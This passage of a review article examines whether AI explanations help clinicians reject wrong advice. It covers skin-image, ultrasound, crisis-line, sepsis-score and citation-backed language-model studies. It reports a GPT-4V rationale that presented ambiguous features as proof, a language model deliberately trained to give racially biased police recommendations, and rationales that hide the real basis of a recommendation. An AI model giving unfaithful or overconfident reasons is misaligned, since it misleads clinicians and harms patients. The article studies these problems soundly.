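Each step down the table brings more benefit from right advice and more harm from wrong advice. Judged by the last column alone, written explanations look best. If the model were right on 833 of 1,000 photographs, written explanations would produce about 40 more correct answers than bare predictions where the model was right, and about 11 more wrong answers where it was wrong. That net gain of 29 depends on the model's accuracy. By the same arithmetic, written explanations would do worse than bare predictions if the model were right less than about 58% of the time.

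Written explanations did more harm than the bare prediction, but the difference was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.035). How much they persuaded people did not depend much on their quality. Three dermatologists scored all the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the model was right, low-quality written explanations helped people more than low-quality heat maps or similar images did.

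GPT-4V rarely invented signs that were not in the photograph. More often, it presented unclear features as though they met the criteria for its diagnosis. In one case, it mistook an irregular but benign mole for melanoma and based its explanation on the mole's uneven shape, colour and border. A dermatologist would know that benign moles can have those features too, but a lay person might take them as proof.

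This happened partly because one network made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons to support it. Those reasons could sound convincing without describing anything in the first network's calculation. Xu and colleagues add that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged a confident tone, and that they used its first answer each time without refining it. GPT-4V dates from 2023 and was several generations old when *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026. A newer model might describe the photographs more accurately, but it might also justify a wrong diagnosis more persuasively if asked to.

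### Physicians and the bare prediction

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They looked at a photograph and typed their three most likely diagnoses, with no list of answers to choose from. Most of the photographs showed eczema, Lyme disease, pityriasis rosea (a common rash that clears by itself) or a rare skin lymphoma. The researchers chose the photographs so that the model would be right about 79% of the time.

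Before they saw any advice, the physicians put the correct diagnosis first in 11.5% of cases and in their top three in 16.1%. Advice raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points, to about 33% and 60%. With advice, they listed the correct diagnosis second or third in roughly a quarter of cases, which suggests that many treated the model's answer as one possibility among several. They would have been right far more often if they had copied the model's first answer instead.

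Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports that clinicians performed best when they saw only the prediction. It raised their share of correct first diagnoses by about 26 percentage points, compared with 17.7 for written explanations, the least helpful form. This difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.27), so it doesn't show that written explanations hold physicians back. But physicians did not get the extra accuracy from them that lay people did.

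The study's main claim about physicians is that they resisted wrong advice. When the model was wrong, their accuracy barely changed, whatever form of explanation they saw. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* attributes this to their clinical experience, which lets them check an explanation against what they already know.

That may be true, but the experiment was poorly suited to measuring it. The physicians were right so rarely on their own that wrong advice could hardly lower their accuracy. Suppose a doctor wrongly guesses psoriasis, the model wrongly suggests eczema, and the doctor switches to eczema. The doctor has followed bad advice, but the score stays at zero because both answers are wrong. Lay people started at almost 70% accuracy, so following wrong advice would have lowered their scores.

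Xu and colleagues tried to allow for difficulty by giving the physicians' task to 320 medical students. More of the students were "deferential", a label for people who gave correct answers only when the model was right. But it also fits people who ignored the model and did not know the answer. If physicians had an 11.5% chance of getting each case right unaided, and the model was wrong about two or three cases, they would miss all of them about three times in four without any influence from the model. People who know less will be labelled deferential more often for the same reason, which also weakens the finding that deferential participants had lower accuracy before they saw advice.

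Written explanations had one clear benefit for physicians, which was to make their confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without advice, and the benefit remained when the model was wrong. A doctor who correctly feels unsure can order a test or refer the patient to a dermatologist. For lay people, written explanations of wrong predictions made confidence a worse guide to accuracy.

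The model that gave this advice was also less accurate than it appeared to the physicians. Its average accuracy across the main diseases was about 48% on its full set of test images, but the researchers arranged for it to be 79% in the experiment. This difference also matters for fairness. In the experiment, advice reduced the gap in physicians' accuracy between light and dark skin from 4.6 to 2.9 percentage points, although neither gap was statistically significant. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier study by Matthew Groh and co-workers in which a tool with 84% accuracy narrowed the gap, but one with 47% accuracy widened it.

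### Seeing the advice first

In each experiment, half of the participants made their own diagnosis before they saw the model's. The other half saw the model's diagnosis immediately, and later reconsidered their answer with the advice hidden. If people fix on the first answer they see, the second group should have followed wrong advice more often.

According to the preprint's abstract, seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes for both lay people and physicians when the model was wrong, but the detailed results are less clear. Final overall accuracy was almost the same in either order for both groups. The share of deferential lay people was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the advice came first, but this difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians, the largest increase in that share was 19 points, with written explanations. The 153 physicians were split across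 eight combinations of explanation and order, about 19 in each, so 19 points is about four physicians.

The published abstract, which Stanford University lists, more cautiously says only that seeing the model's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias". On this evidence, wrong advice probably has more influence when it comes first, but the experiments do not establish how much more. Xu and colleagues nevertheless recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the model's. This takes little effort when a doctor is reading an image, and it records the doctor's independent judgment. The recommendation would be hard to apply to a sepsis alert, which is meant to warn a nurse who does not yet suspect a problem.

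### Estimating the age of a fetus

Group averages can hide opposite effects on individuals. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked nine sonographers and one obstetric doctor to estimate fetal age from ultrasound images of the head. Each participant assessed 65 images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. In the first stage they worked alone, in the second they saw a model's estimate, and in the third they also saw an explanation.

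The model compared parts of the image with parts of its training images and gave an age range spanning about two weeks. Its explanation showed participants the matching parts, with heat maps, so they could see, for example, that a region looked like the same region in a 30-week fetus. Unlike GPT-4V's text, these comparisons were part of the model's calculation, although participants saw only the most important ones.

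Working alone, the participants were wrong by an average of 23.5 days. Seeing the model's estimate reduced this to 15.7 days, and adding an explanation reduced it to 14.3, but the second improvement was not statistically significant. It could also have come from practice, because everyone saw the explanations last. The model alone was wrong by 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by accepting its estimates.

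Between the second and third stages, six participants improved by up to 7.1 days and four got worse by up to 4.6 days. One of those who improved wrote that seeing which parts of the image the model used had increased their trust and understanding. Another found the explanations "very confusing" because the highlighted areas often bore no relation to the image being assessed. A third stopped looking at the model's estimates because they disliked the explanations so much, and their average error rose by 4.4 days. Poor explanations can therefore lead clinicians to ignore a model's good advice, as well as fail to warn them about its errors.

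The team also measured whether participants relied on the model at the right times. A participant relied on it if their new estimate was closer to the model's than their original one had been. This counted as over-reliance if the model was further from the truth than the participant's original estimate. Suppose a sonographer estimates 20 weeks, the model estimates 24, and the sonographer changes the answer to 23. The model's influence is

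(first estimate − second estimate) / (first estimate − model's estimate) = (20 − 23) / (20 − 24) = 0.75

so the sonographer moved three-quarters of the way towards the model. If the fetus was really 25 weeks old, that was sensible. If it was 21 weeks old, it was over-reliance, because the first estimate had been closer. Average influence was 0.65 without explanations and 0.71 with them, and participants relied on the model appropriately for 65.8% and 69.2% of images. Neither change was significant. With explanations, ignoring a better estimate was about twice as common as following a worse one.

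Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to be those who improved. Nothing known about participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. But with only ten people, the study could have missed a real predictor, and the link with perceived helpfulness needs to be tested in a larger group. The task was also unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure the head and look up the fetus's age on a growth chart. None of the participants had used heat maps to analyse images before.

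### Instructions and descriptions

Changing how a model words its advice might reduce over-reliance without any explanation. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022) tested this with text instead of images in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. They recruited 438 clinicians and 516 other people, who each read eight summaries of calls to an imaginary crisis line. Each call concerned a man in a mental health emergency, and the researchers varied his race and religion at random. Participants chose between sending medical help and calling the police, which they were told to do only if they thought the man might become violent.

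One group saw no advice. The others saw advice from a language model that was either unbiased or trained by the researchers to suggest calling the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. Training it on 2,000 short sentences was enough to create the bias. Some participants got the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"), while others got a description that flagged the call for a risk of violence and left the decision to them.

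The table shows odds ratios for the clinicians. In the first two columns, a value above 1 means they were more likely to call the police for the group named. In the last column, it means they were more likely to do so when the model suggested it.

| Advice | African-American (vs. Caucasian) | Muslim (vs. religion not mentioned) | Model suggested police |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | – |
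| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 2.74 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54 | 1.49 | 2.82 |
| Unbiased description | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.57 |
| Biased description | 1.12 | 0.79 | 0.87 |

If clinicians called the police for 30% of Caucasian men, the ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 40% of African-American men in otherwise similar situations. The clinicians showed no such difference without advice, so the biased instructions seem to have created it. The figures for other participants were similar, so medical training gave little protection.

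The descriptions did not produce a significant racial or religious difference. That alone is weak evidence that they prevented one, because only 79 clinicians saw the biased descriptions and the confidence interval for African-American men (0.76 to 1.65) includes 1.54. The last column is stronger evidence, because clinicians followed biased instructions but not biased descriptions, and the two confidence intervals (1.81 to 4.40 and 0.57 to 1.33) do not overlap.

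Descriptions also weakened the influence of the unbiased model, from 2.74 to 1.57. If a model is usually right, a hospital that makes its advice easier to ignore will lose some of the benefit. The experiment can't show how much, because it measured whether participants treated groups equally, not whether they made the correct decision in each call. Adam and colleagues also note that stating race and religion openly may have led participants to suppress prejudices that a name or voice would have triggered.

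People may not like the safer wording. *Describe or Direct?* studied medical imaging students who used a model's explanations to solve staff scheduling problems. The students strongly preferred outputs that told them what to do, and trusted those outputs more. They were not treating patients, but a vendor that chose its wording based on what users preferred might choose the wording that clinicians are less likely to question.

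### Can an explanation justify one decision?

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021, before most of these experiments, that current explanation methods cannot justify a model's decision about an individual patient. They recommended "rigorous internal and external validation of AI models", in a passage quoted by Nicolson and colleagues, as a more direct way to achieve what people want from explanations. Marzyeh Ghassemi later worked on the crisis-line and skin experiments, so these are not fully independent tests of her view.

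Nicolson and colleagues argue that when a heat map highlights a cloudy patch of lung, a doctor has to guess why and will naturally assume that the network recognised pneumonia. They also cite work showing that many heat maps do not depend on the model they are supposed to explain, and that these maps locate abnormalities less well than networks built to do so.

Even an accurate explanation would not show whether the diagnosis was right. If two patients are 85 and only one has pneumonia, the age-biased model will give both a high risk, and both heat maps will highlight bone. A doctor who rejects every prediction with such a map will be right about the patient without pneumonia but wrong about the one who has it. A different model might base its prediction only on the lungs and still be wrong.

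An explanation can still be useful without proving a diagnosis. The doctor with the two patients could treat the bone-centred maps as a reason to disregard the model and rely on the examination and laboratory tests. That would have restored the accuracy that clinicians lost when they used the biased models. The argument against explanations is therefore stronger when they are used to reassure doctors that a prediction is right than when they are used to warn that it has no proper basis. But in Jabbour's experiment, heat maps had little or no measurable effect as warnings either.

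Defenders of explanations can reply that these experiments tested poor explanations on untrained users. The participants in the ultrasound study got written instructions and demonstration videos, but no practice in spotting faulty comparisons. Nicolson and colleagues suggest linking explanations to diagnostic guidelines, training clinicians to use them, and designing software that makes people examine an explanation before they answer. Jabbour told the University of Michigan that explanation tools need a lot more work before they can explain a model's output in terms clinicians understand.

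This reply is somewhat persuasive. Abgrall and colleagues observe that engineers usually want to examine how a model works, while clinicians care whether its output makes clinical sense. An engineer who sees a map that highlights bone knows that something is wrong, and earlier researchers used heat maps in much this way to investigate X-ray models. A hospital doctor who has never seen a faulty map may not know that bone density reveals age, or may assume that the software has found something subtle.

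Still, the experiments are a fair test of what hospitals could install now, because heat maps are among the most common explanations in medical imaging and their users would be busy clinicians with little training. A better format might work, but whoever proposes one should show that it helps trained clinicians reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more right advice. Results for trust or satisfaction would not be enough. The study judged most rigorous in the review of imaging explanations tested 118 non-experts and found that one kind of explanation improved their understanding, trust and satisfaction, but those measures don't show whether they caught more errors.

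### From online cases to hospital wards

Wrong advice can probably mislead clinicians in hospitals too, since it did so in randomized experiments with both X-rays and crisis calls. The size of the effect in hospitals is much harder to predict. Half of the predictions in the X-ray experiment came from biased models, while a hospital's model might be wrong less often or in less obvious ways. Clinicians may become suspicious of a model that often makes mistakes, or stop checking one that has been reliable for months. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether this happens.

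Clinicians on a ward can also examine the patient again, order another test or ask a colleague, all of which could stop a wrong prediction from causing harm. Physicians in the skin experiment had only a photograph and could not ask how long the rash had been there. But they also worked without interruptions and had no other patients waiting. These differences work in opposite directions, so we can't assume that over-reliance would be better or worse on a ward.

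The faults themselves might also be harder to see. Jabbour's team chose biases that produced obviously wrong heat maps. Clinicians who missed those would probably miss a shortcut within the lungs, such as the image grain of a particular scanner.

Studies in hospitals could settle some of this, but few researchers have done them. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* judged only eight of the studies it reviewed, about 16%, to have a low risk of bias. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of models for scans taken at or near the bedside. Fifteen did not mention explanations, three used them only during development, and two showed them to clinical users. None of the 20 tested whether clinical users understood the explanations or changed a decision because of them.

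## Reasons attached to risk scores and treatment advice

Explanations for models that score patients from their records are usually lists of inputs, because there is no image to colour. For example, a screen might show how much a lactate result and an antibiotic order each raised a patient's sepsis score. The usual method, SHAP, applies a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

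### How SHAP divides up a score

Suppose a sepsis model has only two inputs, the patient's lactate level and whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics. The numbers here are invented.

| Inputs available to the model | Predicted risk |
| --- | --- |
| Neither (the average for all patients) | 7% |
| High lactate | 12% |
| Antibiotic order | 25% |
| Both | 34% |

The patient's score is 34%, which is 27 points above average. Each input's share of those points depends on which one comes first. If lactate comes first, it adds 5 points and the antibiotic order then adds 22. If the order comes first, it adds 18 and lactate adds 9. SHAP takes the average over both sequences:

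lactate = (5 + 9) / 2 = 7 points

antibiotic order = (22 + 18) / 2 = 20 points

The shares add up to 27, as the method guarantees. Three inputs can be ordered in only six ways, but the 66 inputs of Epic's second sepsis model can be ordered in more than 10⁹² ways, so software has to sample the orderings or use mathematical shortcuts.

Clinicians who advised on *Understanding and Predicting Cognitive Improvement of Young Adults in Ischemic Stroke Rehabilitation* wanted a list of the most influential inputs to compare the model's reasoning with their own. In the sepsis example, such a list could show a nurse that the score mostly reflects a colleague's suspicion, the same kind of leakage that made Epic's first model look more accurate than it was. If she already knew about the antibiotic order, she should not treat the 34% as an independent second opinion. She might also notice that the lactate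 result was out of date or belonged to another patient.

She could not tell from the list whether 34% was accurate, because the points add up to the model's output even when that output is wrong. If only 15% of patients like this one had sepsis, the model would overstate the risk more than twofold, but the list would still show 20 points and 7. A list for a model trained to predict spending would look just as clear, and its points would explain the predicted spending.

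The points do not measure cause and effect either. Cancelling the antibiotic order would lower this patient's score from 34% to 12%, but it might kill the patient. This limits how clinicians can use a list of reasons, though the list can still give them ideas. *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* points out that a bare 78% chance of low blood pressure after anaesthesia begins gives a doctor nothing to act on, whereas a list that includes the drug dose suggests reconsidering the dose. It adds that only prospective studies can show whether acting on such lists helps patients.

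### Different reasons for the same alert

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same score without either being wrong. Suppose the model gains a third input, an order for a blood culture, which doctors usually place together with the antibiotic order. Either order adds 20 percentage points to the risk, but both together add no more than one. High lactate adds 8 points. A patient with both orders and high lactate has a risk score of 35%.

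An alternative to SHAP is to remove one input at a time and see how far the score falls.

| Input | Points from SHAP | Fall when removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Antibiotic order | 10 | 0 |
| Blood culture order | 10 | 0 |
| High lactate | 8 | 8 |

Removing the antibiotic order doesn't change the score, because the culture order still supplies the same 20 points. SHAP splits those points between the two orders. A nurse who saw the SHAP list would conclude that the score came mostly from her colleagues' decisions, which would give her a clue to the leakage. The other list would give her no such clue, because it would suggest that the score came from a blood test.

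Methods also differ in how they replace a missing input, since most models cannot run with a gap. One version of SHAP fills the gap with values from randomly chosen patients. Another uses values from patients who are otherwise similar. This second version can give points to high lactate even when the model ignores lactate, because patients with high lactate are more likely to have antibiotic orders. LIME makes altered copies of the patient's data and fits a simple formula to the model's scores for them, so its list of reasons depends partly on which copies it makes.

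In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) showed real disagreements of this kind to seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. The alerts came from a model that warns up to eight hours before a patient's vital signs set off the hospital's standard alarm. For one patient, two methods each listed three main factors. The vital sign that triggered the alarm was the first method's top factor but was not on the second method's list.

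Conflicting explanations mostly didn't bother the clinicians as long as the alert was accurate. One senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great" and examine the patient to find out what was wrong. That is a sensible response when the alert is a prompt to check on a patient. But the researchers showed only correct alerts, and clinicians on a ward don't know in advance which alerts are correct. The interviews therefore can't show whether conflicting explanations would help anyone spot a false alert.

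Rahman and colleagues also concluded that explanations matter most when clinicians are deciding whether to trust a new tool, and less once they are familiar with it. This is plausible, but it is better understood as the clinicians' forecast of how their trust would develop. The researchers interviewed each of the 14 clinicians once, for an hour at most. None had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work; eleven had used simpler software and three worked with paper charts. If their forecast is right, they would pay least attention to explanations after months of reliable alerts, when they might also have stopped checking the scores.

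Many of them said they would trust an explanation more if it matched their own thinking. Heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff reacted similarly to SHAP in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*. One said that the top factor "matches what I would have guessed at first glance", although another had to ask what a SHAP value was. Such agreement is weak evidence that a score is right. Doctors expect high lactate and an antibiotic order in a patient with sepsis, so an explanation of the leaking model in the example would easily match their thinking.

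### Acceptance is easier to measure than error detection

Clinicians can read these lists once someone shows them how. In *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026) tested 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other providers on eight readings each. The participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 readings, and all 30 preferred the screen that included the values. But the study measured only comprehension and preference. A clinician who correctly reads "antibiotic order: 20 points" may still follow a wrong score.

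*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) came closer to measuring decisions. In the study, 63 surgeons and physicians considered short cases about ordering blood products before an operation. They made a decision on each case, saw a model's advice and then decided again. Across different cases, every doctor saw the advice alone, with SHAP values, and with SHAP values plus an explanation in clinical terms.

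The researchers used the ultrasound study's measure of how far each doctor moved towards the advice, where 0.5 means moving halfway.

| | Advice alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Senior doctors | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

The clinical explanation persuaded doctors most, and the change was largest among senior doctors, who had given the bare advice the least weight. Surgeons moved much less than other doctors. Their average rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Trust, satisfaction and usability ratings also rose with each added layer of explanation.

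These results are evidence that explanations make clinicians more willing to accept advice. They do not show whether explanations help clinicians reject bad advice, because the outcomes measured were acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability.

An explanation's format can also matter more than its content. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP against a method that removes one input at a time, with members of the public and medical students as participants. They trusted the removal method more and felt they understood it better, apparently mostly because they preferred text to charts. A vendor could therefore raise trust by rewriting a chart as sentences, without making the model or its explanation more accurate.

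AICare, a system that Chinese hospitals use in kidney medicine and obstetrics, charts how a patient's risk has changed over successive visits and lists the inputs that contributed most. Clinicians can select an input to see its history, or compare the patient with others. A language model summarises the findings and recommends a diagnosis. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*, Zhu, Sui and colleagues (2026) asked 16 clinicians to assess cases with and without AICare.

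With AICare, the clinicians reported less mental effort and more confidence in their diagnoses, but their accuracy stayed about the same. The added confidence is not obviously an improvement, because a doctor who feels sure is less likely to order another test or ask a colleague. It might be harmless if the clinicians had been too unsure before. With only 16 participants, the study could have missed a modest gain or loss in accuracy. Overall accuracy also doesn't measure how often clinicians followed a wrong prediction.

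Senior clinicians using AICare examined the underlying data more actively and took slightly longer, apparently to look for faults in the system's reasoning. Junior clinicians interacted with it less and used it to organise their own analysis. If this pattern holds more widely, the clinicians best able to notice an error are also the most likely to look for one, and a hospital that gives the tool mainly to junior staff would be less likely to catch its errors.

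The AICare study is typical in size. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 31 studies that tested explanations on people, and most of them had fewer than 25 clinicians. More than 80% of the studies used post hoc methods such as SHAP and heat maps. Explanations generally increased trust and confidence, but often increased mental effort and did not always fit the way clinicians reason.

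A study of that size can detect a strong preference, but probably not a moderate change in over-reliance. If clinicians rejected 50% of wrong recommendations without explanations and 65% with them, the improvement would be valuable, but researchers would need about 170 decisions about wrong recommendations in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Twenty clinicians who each saw two wrong recommendations per condition would supply only 40 per condition.

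Studies that included wrong advice give little reason for confidence that explanations help clinicians catch it. Orlowska, in a thesis at the University of Pavia, tested explanations of a model that recommended either hospital or home care for patients with COVID-19. Clinicians followed 86% of its recommendations, but only half were correct, so even if they followed every correct one, they must also have followed at least 72% of the wrong ones. The study had no group without explanations, so clinicians might have followed just as many wrong recommendations without them. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, from the same project, recorded ten clinicians' perceptions of three kinds of explanation and their preferences among them.

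Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, gave 19 intensive care doctors safe and unsafe treatment recommendations with explanations, and recorded where they looked. The doctors looked more at unsafe recommendations than at safe ones, but they did not look more at the explanations that came with the unsafe ones. They seem to have noticed the problem from the advice itself, without studying the reasons for it.

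### TREWS and the request for confirmation

Some hospitals use the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), a sepsis warning system developed at Johns Hopkins University. It shows the findings behind each alert and requires a clinician to confirm or reject the suspicion of sepsis, which makes the clinician compare the findings with the patient. With San Diego's COMPOSER, by contrast, a nurse can respond to an alert simply by saying that a doctor will be told.

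Adams and colleagues published the main study of TREWS in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. It covered five hospitals and 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they received antibiotics. After adjustment for differences between patients, the in-hospital death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did. That is a large difference, and unlike most of the evidence about explanations, it concerns patients' survival.

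The TREWS study compared patients whose alerts were confirmed promptly with patients whose alerts were confirmed late or never. The system displayed its findings for both groups, so the study does not show that the explanation saved lives. Clinicians may confirm more quickly when sepsis is obvious or when they have enough time to examine the patient, and in either case the patient might have received antibiotics early even without TREWS. Statistical adjustment can account for age or blood pressure, but hardly for how busy a doctor was.

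Even if prompt confirmation did save lives, the benefit could have come from the alert, the findings, the request for confirmation or the treatment that followed. To isolate the effect of the explanation, a hospital could show the findings with a random subset of alerts and ask for confirmation of every alert. It would also have to count how often clinicians confirmed false alerts. The mortality comparison covers only patients who had sepsis, so it cannot show whether the findings helped clinicians reject alerts for patients without it.

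### Treatment advice with sources attached

Language models can supply written reasons for treatment advice, and a newer approach links those reasons to published evidence. Peeken (2025) and co-workers in Munich proposed atomic fact-checking, which Vladika, Domres and colleagues (2026) present in *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*. Software splits a language model's answer into single factual claims, compares each one with passages from medical guidelines, and rewrites any claim that the guidelines contradict. A doctor can check one sentence against one passage, which is much easier than judging a whole page of fluent advice.

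*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust* (2026), a randomised trial of 356 clinicians, found that they trusted cancer treatment advice more when it came as separate claims linked to guidelines. This result does not show whether they became better at rejecting wrong advice.

Advice can also be wrong even when every claim in it agrees with the guidelines. Suppose a model recommends a drug for stage III cancer and correctly cites the guideline, but the patient's scan shows stage IV, or the patient has kidney failure that the advice omits. A doctor who checked each sentence against the guideline would find nothing wrong. To catch the error, the doctor would have to compare the advice with the patient's record and consider what the advice left out.

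The clearest evidence on rejecting wrong advice comes from Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone. They then saw CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own answer.

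The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers the cases in which either the physician's first answer or CORA's was right, but not both.

| Did a cited source seem to support CORA's answer? | CORA right: physician adopted its answer | CORA wrong: physician kept own right answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
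| Yes | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| No | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians abandoned their own right answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one, compared with 2 of 25 when the wrong answer had no apparent support. This suggests that citations can make wrong advice more persuasive, as the written explanations of skin images did for lay people.

But the 92% in the second row overstates how well physicians did when they saw no support, because they also rejected two-thirds of the correct advice. They kept 23 right answers but missed 33 chances to correct wrong ones. CORA was right twice as often as the physician in these cases, even without apparent support. By the study's counts, physicians would have scored about 87.5% if they had accepted every answer from CORA, more than they scored by judging the sources themselves.

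A supporting source was still a useful sign that CORA was right. When most of the physicians who rated a question found support in at least one source, CORA was right 92.9% of the time, compared with 65.8% when they did not. But physicians who already had the right answer treated a supporting source as stronger evidence than it was. Following CORA blindly would also have been unwise in harder cases, such as recent case reports, on which the same kind of language model scored far lower even with sources.

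The study's figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions. The researchers also did not randomly assign which answers seemed well supported, so a physician who was already wavering may have been more inclined to see support in a source. Nobody saw CORA's answers without sources, so the experiment can't show how many right answers physicians would have abandoned if given the same advice without them. Answering that would require a randomised comparison of wrong answers with and without citations.

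Training may not be enough to prevent such mistakes. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians completed a 20-hour course on AI, then worked through six invented cases with optional help from ChatGPT. The researchers randomly split the physicians into two groups, gave one group error-free suggestions, and inserted serious errors into the other group's. The physicians who got the flawed suggestions scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The course did not remove the harm, and without an untrained group, the trial could not show whether the course reduced it.

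### Whether written reasons describe how the advice arose

A written rationale is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that produced the advice. A true rationale can still be unfaithful. For example, a language model could recommend against surgery because the patient is old, then write that the patient is frail. If the patient is frail, the statement is accurate and a doctor may find it convincing, but it hides the role of age.

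The way language models produce text does not guarantee a faithful account of how an answer was reached. In the skin experiments, for example, GPT-4V was explaining another network's diagnosis. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the text can influence the answer, but it can still leave out something else that affected it, such as the patient's age in the surgery example.

Step-by-step reasoning can also affect readers much as explanations added afterwards do. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) distinguishes the two in principle, but notes that in experiments almost every type of explanation has changed how much weight clinicians give to advice, without necessarily helping them tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

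Citations let a physician check whether a source supports an answer by reading both, which is what Chanda and colleagues asked about CORA. A supporting source doesn't show that the model used it, because the model might have given the same answer anyway. The researchers also warn that generated answers may not reflect the retrieved sources even when the citations look relevant. Atomic fact-checking may make a rationale more accurate but less faithful to the model's reasoning. If the software rewrites a false claim after the model has reached its recommendation, the corrected text no longer shows the mistake that may have led to that recommendation.

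One way to avoid this problem is to build the rationale from the steps that decide the outcome. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) does this in VERDICT, which matches patients to clinical trials. Its rationales draw on the evidence and assumptions its solver used to reach a decision, and they list missing information that could change the result. A clinician who compared them with another system's rationales, without knowing which was which, rated their support for decisions at 4.94 on average, against 3.81. One clinician's opinion of their usefulness doesn't show that such rationales would stop a busy doctor from enrolling the wrong patient. The approach also suits trial matching unusually well because trials have written entry criteria, whereas there is no comparable list of rules for deciding who will develop sepsis.

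For other systems, researchers can test faithfulness by changing the input. In the surgery example, they could change the patient's age from 82 to 60, leave every sign of frailty in place and run the model again. If the recommendation changed, age must have affected it, and a rationale that mentioned only frailty was incomplete. They would need to repeat this for many patients and run each version several times, because language models can give different answers to the same question. A hospital could run this test without seeing inside the model, but a doctor could not do it with only one patient and one paragraph of reasons.

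## Publishing facts about the model, and what the law requires

A rival proposal is to tell clinicians what the model predicts, where it has worked and when not to use it, instead of giving a reason for each score. These facts are the same for every patient, so a hospital can check them once and print them on a page.

The best-known version began at Duke University in North Carolina, where a team had built a model that predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in hospital. The team wanted it to prompt early conversations about the goals of care. Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020) report in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users* that someone at a planning meeting asked whether the model could also help decide who went to intensive care. The model had done well at Duke and at other hospitals, but it had learned from patients who received life-saving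 treatment. As with asthma in the pneumonia records, a low predicted risk might reflect the care that a hospital would then withhold. The team's *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet that warns against using the score to ration intensive care, a warning that a list of reasons for one patient's score would not have contained.

### The Model Facts label

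Sendak, Gao and colleagues developed the idea into a "Model Facts" label, which imitates the labels on food and medicines. It is for the clinicians who use the score, and each hospital is supposed to have its own. DIHI's *Model Facts* (2025), the current template from the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, has these main sections:

| Section | What goes in it |
| --- | --- |
| Heading | Model's name and version, hospital, dates of approval and last update, developer's contact details |
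| Summary | What the model does, in a few sentences |
| Mechanism | Outcome predicted, form of the score, target patients, time of prediction, input data, sensitive attributes among the inputs, place and period of the training data, type of model |
| Validation and performance | How common the condition is, AUROC, PPV at 60% sensitivity, and sensitivity at a PPV of 20%, with separate rows for training, local and outside patients |
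| Uses and directions | Intended users, the action a score should prompt, benefits, suitable decisions, what to do before using the model |
| Warnings | Risks, unsuitable settings and decisions, limits on use elsewhere, when to stop using the model |
| Other information | Exact definition of the outcome, publications, trials, who paid for the model and who tested it |

The 2025 template also has sections on fairness and on monitoring after launch.

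The next table is a short example for version 2 of the Epic Sepsis Model at the University of Michigan. Its entries come from the 2026 validation by Wong and colleagues and the list of inputs by Dutta and colleagues. Neither Epic nor the hospital has approved it.

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Outcome | Sepsis under the Sepsis-3 definition |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100, updated every 15 minutes |
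| Target patients | Adults in the emergency department or admitted to hospital |
| Inputs | Age, diagnoses, laboratory results, vital signs, nursing assessments, medicines, procedures, earlier use of care |
| Model type and training | Gradient-boosted trees, tuned on the hospital's own past inpatients |
| Local performance, November 2024 to March 2025 | 4.1% of encounters with sepsis; AUROC 0.82; PPV 13% at 60% sensitivity |
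| Performance elsewhere | AUROC 0.85 to 0.92; PPV 20% to 26% at 60% sensitivity, with a separately tuned model at each site |
| Use | To prompt a clinician to assess the patient, not to diagnose sepsis |
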